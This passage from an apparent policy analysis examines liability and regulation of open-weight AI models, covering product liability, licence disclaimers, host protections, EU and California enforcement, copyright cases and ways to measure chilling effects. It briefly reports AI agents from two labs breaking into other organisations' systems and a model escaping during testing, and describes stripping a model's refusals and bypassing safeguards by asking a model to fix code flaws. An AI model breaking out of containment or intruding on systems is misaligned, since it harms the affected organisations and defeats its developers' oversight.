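If weights count as a product, the family would usually have to show that a safer design was reasonably available. They could point to filtering the training data, although filtering is less practical for hacking than for biology.

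C's modification gives A another defence. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker was injured when he put his hand through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, even if it could have foreseen the change. Removing a model's refusals resembles cutting that hole. But the same court later allowed a claim over a forklift whose maker had designed its protective guard to be removable. The family would argue that the refusals in A's model are more like the forklift's guard, since people can remove them in minutes.

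States disagree on this point. New Jersey's courts, for example, let a jury consider whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the modification. A's liability for C's version could therefore depend on where the family sues.

### What C and other volunteers risk

C can be negligent without being in business. If C removed the refusals on purpose and advertised the model as "uncensored", the family could argue that C should have expected criminals to use it. C would have the same defence as A, that the criminal broke the chain of causation. A volunteer who weakened the safeguards by accident would have a stronger defence, particularly if they had rerun the refusal tests.

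The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields volunteers for nonprofits from liability for ordinary carelessness. It might protect someone who helps a nonprofit publish a model, but it would not protect C, who works alone. The volunteer who fixed a bug in vLLM faces little risk of liability, because the family would have to connect that fix to the patient's death.

C probably can't afford to compensate the family, so the family has a reason to sue A. Nobel and colleagues note that small developers often can't afford to defend even a weak lawsuit. The main risk for a volunteer may therefore be the cost of defending a suit, even if they win.

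### What a licence disclaimer can do

The MIT and Apache licences provide software "as is" and disclaim liability for harm. This disclaimer is a contract term, or a condition of permission to use the software, so it mainly affects the person who accepts the licence. If a company downloads A's model and loses money because the model works badly, the disclaimer will usually protect A.

The patient never accepted A's licence. American courts stopped limiting such claims to a manufacturer's own customers after *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which a car wheel collapsed and injured a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. A's disclaimer therefore should not defeat the family's claim, although no court has ruled on such a disclaimer in a case about model weights. A could add a term requiring C to repay any compensation A owes, but that term would be worth little if C has no money.

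The business user often bears the cost. The missing indemnity that Cooley warns about includes protection against claims over harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. Nobel and colleagues suggest that courts or lawmakers could require business users to check a model in proportion to the risk, for example by reading the model card and known security warnings. A hospital would have to check much more than a company that uses the model to sort its email. Courts have not yet clarified when published test results create this kind of duty.

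### Sites that host model files

Hugging Face has a possible defence that A and C lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that its users provide. No court has decided whether model weights count as "information" under this law, but if they do, it may block many claims against the site for hosting C's weights.

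The family could argue that the site distributed a dangerous product rather than published information. In 2020, a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a defective laptop battery that another company sold through its website. But Amazon had stored and shipped the battery and taken a share of the price. A site that hosts C's file for free is harder to treat as a seller.

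What the site knows also affects its liability. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies did not aid a terrorist attack merely by knowing that terrorists used their services. A host that ignores repeated warnings about a specific model built for crime would have a weaker defense than one that knows only that some users misuse models. Section 230 does not protect anyone from federal criminal law, including the law on child sexual abuse material.

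Nobel and colleagues suggest that courts could hold a host liable when misuse was foreseeable and the host could have prevented it. This would give hosts a reason to remove the most dangerous files, but it could also make them delete harmless ones, since a site as large as Hugging Face can't examine every file closely.

The introduction to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act states that hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it commercially. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly after learning of the material. A site that also runs C's model on its own servers is harder to protect under American or European law, because it produces the model's answers and can monitor the people who request them.

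## Enforcement so far and the evidence of a chilling effect

By early December 2026, no authority had publicly used a frontier safety law against a developer over an open-weight release. Official announcements and press reports in English, French, German and Chinese contain no such case, but they would not reveal a confidential inquiry or a private warning that led a company to change its plans.

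A law can also change behaviour without producing any cases. A developer might keep its weights private because it fears a lawsuit, even though publishing them would be lawful. This is called a chilling effect. Opponents of SB 1047 predicted a large one, but such effects are hard to measure because companies rarely announce the models they decided not to release.

### The AI Office's first requests

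The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the AI Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so it saw this approach first-hand.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their weights, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

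Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients. Meta and Mistral were among the companies that did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received a request. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* describes the recipients as companies "worldwide", so Chinese developers could be among them.

The copyright requests matter for open weights, even though a request for information is not an accusation, because the open-source exemption does not cover the training summary. A missing summary is also easy to prove, so it is probably the most likely ground for a first case against an open-weight developer. Such a developer would find the question about monitoring harder to answer, except about its own hosted service.

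The Commission has put the most pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. It is uncertain whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there were and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

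Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Commission's public mention of a recall in connection with actual incidents as new. OpenAI and Anthropic could recall their closed models within hours.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

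California has gone further than the EU. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). OpenAI also publishes the weights of gpt-oss, but the case is about what happened while it developed and tested models on its own systems.

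A similar case over an open-weight release would be harder to bring under SB 53, because releasing a dangerous model is not itself a ground for a penalty. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists only four grounds for penalizing a large developer: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about its risks or framework, failing to report an incident, and breaking its own safety framework.

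### Privacy orders against DeepSeek

Open-weight developers have faced more enforcement action under older laws, mostly over their hosted services. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority had asked what personal data DeepSeek collected and where it stored that data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

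The order covered DeepSeek's app and website, but not its weights. People in Italy could still download R1 from Hugging Face and run it on their own computers. A local copy does not normally send users' questions to DeepSeek, so it avoids the authority's main privacy concern.

South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app for about two months in 2025. Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app from their stores. Neither regulator had a similar way to restrict copies of the weights that people already had.

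### Copyright cases about weights

Copyright cases bear more directly on publishing weights. If a model's weights legally count as containing copies of the works it was trained on, anyone who distributes the weights may be distributing those copies.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), England's High Court considered this question about Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the model's training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. It still argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs by making the model available there.

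The judge accepted that something intangible, such as model weights, could be an infringing copy, but ruled that Stable Diffusion's weights were not because they did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won a narrow trademark claim because some early versions of the model had produced images with Getty's watermarks. It received permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

A week after the High Court's judgment, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's closed models contained copies of memorised song lyrics. If higher courts adopt the Munich view and apply it to open weights, publishing a model that has memorised protected works could infringe copyright with every download.

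American courts have not settled the matter. In 2024, a federal judge let artists pursue a claim that Stability encouraged infringement by distributing Stable Diffusion. The artists cited the chief executive's statement that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file. In 2025, another federal judge ruled that Meta's use of thirteen authors' books to train Llama was fair use, largely because the authors had not shown that this use harmed the market for their work.

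A developer's lawyers therefore have real copyright cases to worry about when they consider publishing weights. Any resulting delay in a release would be an effect of copyright law, not frontier safety law.

### Cases over sexual deepfakes

Prosecutors have pursued both people who misuse open image models and businesses that build on those models. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that turn photographs of clothed people into fake nude images. The lawsuit alleged that such sites use adapted versions of open-source models, but it did not target the models' original developers. The same year, federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children, but did not charge Stability AI.

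California has also investigated xAI over sexual images made with its Grok chatbot, and Bonta sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in January 2026, according to The Criterion AI. xAI has published the weights of older Grok models, but the investigation concerns a service that the company runs and can change.

The EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images could lead to a different kind of case, against someone who releases an unsafe open-source system.

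### The order against Anthropic

The harshest American intervention of 2026 applied to closed models. In June, the Commerce Department issued an order restricting foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such an order can also affect a customer's automated tools if they pass a foreign employee's requests to the model.

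The government was concerned that people could bypass Fable 5's refusals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the bypass as essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence and argued that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same work. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

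Anthropic also warned that applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases of frontier models. It had an obvious interest in saying so. But if one narrow way around the safeguards were enough to justify an order, no capable open-weight model could meet the standard, because people can remove an open model's refusals altogether.

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic added filters that block more cybersecurity requests and sent some routine coding work to its older Opus 4.8 model. It also promised the government access to models before their release, and the department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Each of these remedies depended on Anthropic's control of the model, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights.

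AI Frontiers argues that vague standards disadvantage open developers, since closed developers can more easily show that they control how people use their models. That is true of many proposed rules, but closed developers have faced the toughest enforcement so far, partly because an authority can get quick results by giving them an order.

### Why there are few cases

The main reason may be that the laws are new. By early December, the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months, California's law had been in force for eleven months, and New York's and Illinois's laws had not started. Bonta took about three months to go from a formal investigation to a lawsuit, even though the incident was well publicised. Developers of older models, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's original R1, also have until August 2027 to publish their training summaries, according to the European Commission's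 *General FAQ*.

The state laws also cover few open-weight developers. Many companies that publish open weights are below the revenue or computing threshold for fines.

Regulators have limited staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. A small team will probably start with companies whose models have already caused incidents.

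Rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. DeepSeek, for example, first told Italy that European law did not apply to it. A foreign company has more reason to cooperate if it runs a service in Europe. Italy's competition authority later closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot could give false answers.

Developers may also be complying, but the public cannot easily tell because much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves. An open letter described by Uuk asks the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about training compute and test results. Without such checks, a lack of enforcement cases could mean either that developers are complying or that violations have gone unnoticed.

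The absence of cases so far is weak evidence of compliance, because it would be likely even if violations were fairly common. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a law covers eight open-weight releases, one release in ten breaks it, and the regulator detects half of all violations. Each release then has a 5% chance of leading to a case, and the chance of no cases at all is 0.95^8, or about 66%.

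### Licences that exclude Europe

Licences that exclude particular places are the clearest evidence that law affects releases. A developer that fears copying has reason to keep its weights private everywhere, because competitors can download them in any country. If a developer publishes a model worldwide under a licence that excludes the EU, EU law is a likely explanation.

Meta did this with Llama 3.2 in September 2024. Its terms gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the vision models, which can analyse images as well as text. Europeans could still use products that others had built on those models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had a similar restriction.

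Meta had told Axios in July 2024 that it would withhold such models because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that the problem was privacy law's effect on how Meta could train models on Europeans' data, not the AI Act. Meta's releases support this. Two months before Llama 3.2, Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B without excluding Europe, although its training compute was almost four times the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The smaller Llama 3.2 vision model, with 11 billion weights, was far below the threshold, but Meta excluded Europeans from using it. If fear of the Act's frontier rules had been the main reason, Meta would more likely have withheld the 405B model and released the vision model.

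Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has used broader exclusions. Its 2024 licence for Hunyuan-Large did not apply in the EU, and its licences for several later Hunyuan models, including its video and 3D models, also excluded the UK and South Korea. The licences do not give a reason, but the list of territories does not match the frontier rules well. The UK has no frontier safety law, and South Korea's AI law took effect only in January 2026. Tencent's lawyers may have been thinking of privacy, copyright or AI regulation in general.

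Despite these exclusions, anyone in Europe can still download the model files, though without permission to use them. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company then builds the model into a product for sale there, that company becomes the model's provider. A small European business could therefore take on legal duties that the original developer avoided. A developer that excludes the EU also loses the Act's open-source exemption, because the licence no longer lets everyone use the model.

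The Act does not make such exclusions inevitable. In August 2026, the month the Commission's power to impose fines began, Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a licence that applies worldwide.

### Delayed and withheld releases

When a developer keeps a model private everywhere, its reasons are harder to separate.

| Possible reason | What developers would tend to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
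| Fear of law | Exclude some countries, or stay just below legal thresholds | Llama 3.2's vision models |
| Sales | Keep the best models closed and publish weaker or older ones | Meta's releases since 2026 |
| Fear of copying | Keep even older models closed | The leading American laboratories |
| Worry about misuse | Delay a release for tests, or withhold a model that fails them | gpt-oss |

AI Frontiers cites Meta's 2025 delay of Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and Meta's statement that more capable models raised "novel safety concerns". But the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough to justify releasing it, so the delay is a poor example of the law keeping a model from the public.

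Meta's business also changed. In 2024, Zuckerberg explained the company's openness partly by saying that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". By July 2026, Meta was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, which gave it a commercial reason to keep some weights private.

OpenAI's history is also evidence against a mainly legal explanation. The company published no open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025, and for most of that time none of the frontier safety laws was in force. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld even the model's size, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. It released gpt-oss three days after the EU's duties for new models began.

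Chinese developers keep some models closed too. Alibaba, which has published more popular open-weight models than almost any other developer, kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in 2025. American state laws could not have caused that decision, because none was in force yet.

Fear of copying is a separate motive from sales, although the two are related. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. A competitor that wants to learn from a closed model has to send it huge numbers of requests, which the developer may notice and block. A competitor that has the weights can produce as many answers as it likes on its own machines and see the probability the model gives each possible next word. An older model may no longer bring in much money but could still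 help a competitor catch up.

To address this, the Manhattan Institute would protect laboratories from antitrust claims when they work together against theft and distillation, rather than remove safety rules. In return, the laboratories would have to agree to publish capable models on a regular schedule after independent risk assessments. If copying is the main obstacle to releasing models, this could lead to more releases than weaker safety laws would.

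Developers have also withdrawn models because of misuse or complaints. In 2025, Microsoft took down VibeVoice, an open speech model, after finding that people had used it in ways the company had not intended. Google removed Gemma from its AI Studio website after a US senator complained that the model had invented a serious criminal allegation against her. Google may have acted partly out of fear of defamation law, but it restricted only the hosted service and left the weights available for download.

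### Surveys and release counts

Surveys show that people worry about legal rules, but not that the rules have stopped releases. In 2022, Germany's appliedAI Initiative and several partners surveyed 113 European AI startups about an early draft of the AI Act. About 16% said they were considering giving up AI development or moving outside the EU. The survey asked about plans and covered AI startups of every kind, and the draft predated the final Act's rules on general-purpose models.

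McKinsey, Mozilla and the McGovern Foundation surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and developers in *Open source technology in the age of AI* (2025). Just over half named regulatory compliance as a concern about using open-source AI, and slightly more named cybersecurity. The respondents were mainly people deciding whether to use open models. No published survey appears to have asked open-weight developers whether a frontier safety law had made them cancel a release.

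The number of public models on Hugging Face rose from one million in September 2024 to more than three million in 2026. During that time, the EU's duties and California's law took effect. But most of these files are small models or modified versions that frontier rules barely apply to, so the total could keep rising even if every large company stopped publishing its best model.

Recent releases of larger models don't suggest such a stop either. Muse Spark Open, Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo all came out after the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Three came from companies based in Europe or the United States, where authorities could easily reach them.

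Chinese developers have continued to supply European customers. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that Siemens is building Qwen into its product design software, and that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% by switching to DeepSeek's V3. Roughly 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, but no Chinese model developer was among them. Developers have less to fear from the law if they don't expect European regulators to enforce it against them. If the law deters anyone, it may mostly deter companies that intend to obey it, and their customers could switch to companies that don't intend to.

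Simply comparing the number of releases before and after a law would reveal only a very large effect, because there are so few frontier models. Suppose developers release an average of 12 large open-weight models a year, and a new law stops a quarter of them, so the expected number falls to nine. If releases are independent of one another, there would be nine or fewer in about one year out of four even without the law.

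### A comparison that could isolate the law's effect

A better study would compare models above a legal threshold with similar models just below it. For each group, researchers would work out what share of new models had open weights before and after the law. Commercial pressure and fear of copying should affect both groups, while most of the law's duties affect only one. The estimated effect of the law is

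(A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁),

where A is the open share above the threshold, B is the open share below it, and 1 and 2 mean before and after the law.

Suppose the open share falls from 50% to 35% above the threshold and from 60% to 52% below it. Subtracting the 8-point fall among smaller models, to account for trends that affected both groups, leaves a 7-point fall that the law may have caused, rather than the full 15 points from a simple count.

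This comparison works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the law. Larger models cost more and are worth more to competitors, so developers might close them faster for commercial reasons. Researchers could reduce that problem by looking only at models close to the threshold, but there may be too few of them. The state laws allow a second comparison because they also have a revenue test. Two developers could train models of the same size and face very different duties because one earns $450 million a year and the other $550 million.

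Companies might keep their models just below the EU's threshold to avoid its rules. If many models suddenly appeared with 9×10^24 operations, that would be good evidence that the law had an effect, even if developers published all of them. The comparison would not detect this effect, because those models would count as unaffected. Developers may also change their plans when a law passes rather than when it takes effect, so the "before" period should end well before the vote.

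Comparing countries with and without a rule would be less reliable. If an American company decided not to publish a model because of a European rule, Americans would lose access to it too. The United States would count as a country without the rule, even though its developers were responding to it.

Researchers would also need information that companies often keep private, including how much compute each model used. Internal records of release decisions would help most, especially drafts written before the company chose its public explanation. These could show that lawyers recommended against a release, the sales team wanted to charge for the model, and the safety tests were unfinished. The decision would then have several causes, and the company might have made it even without the law.
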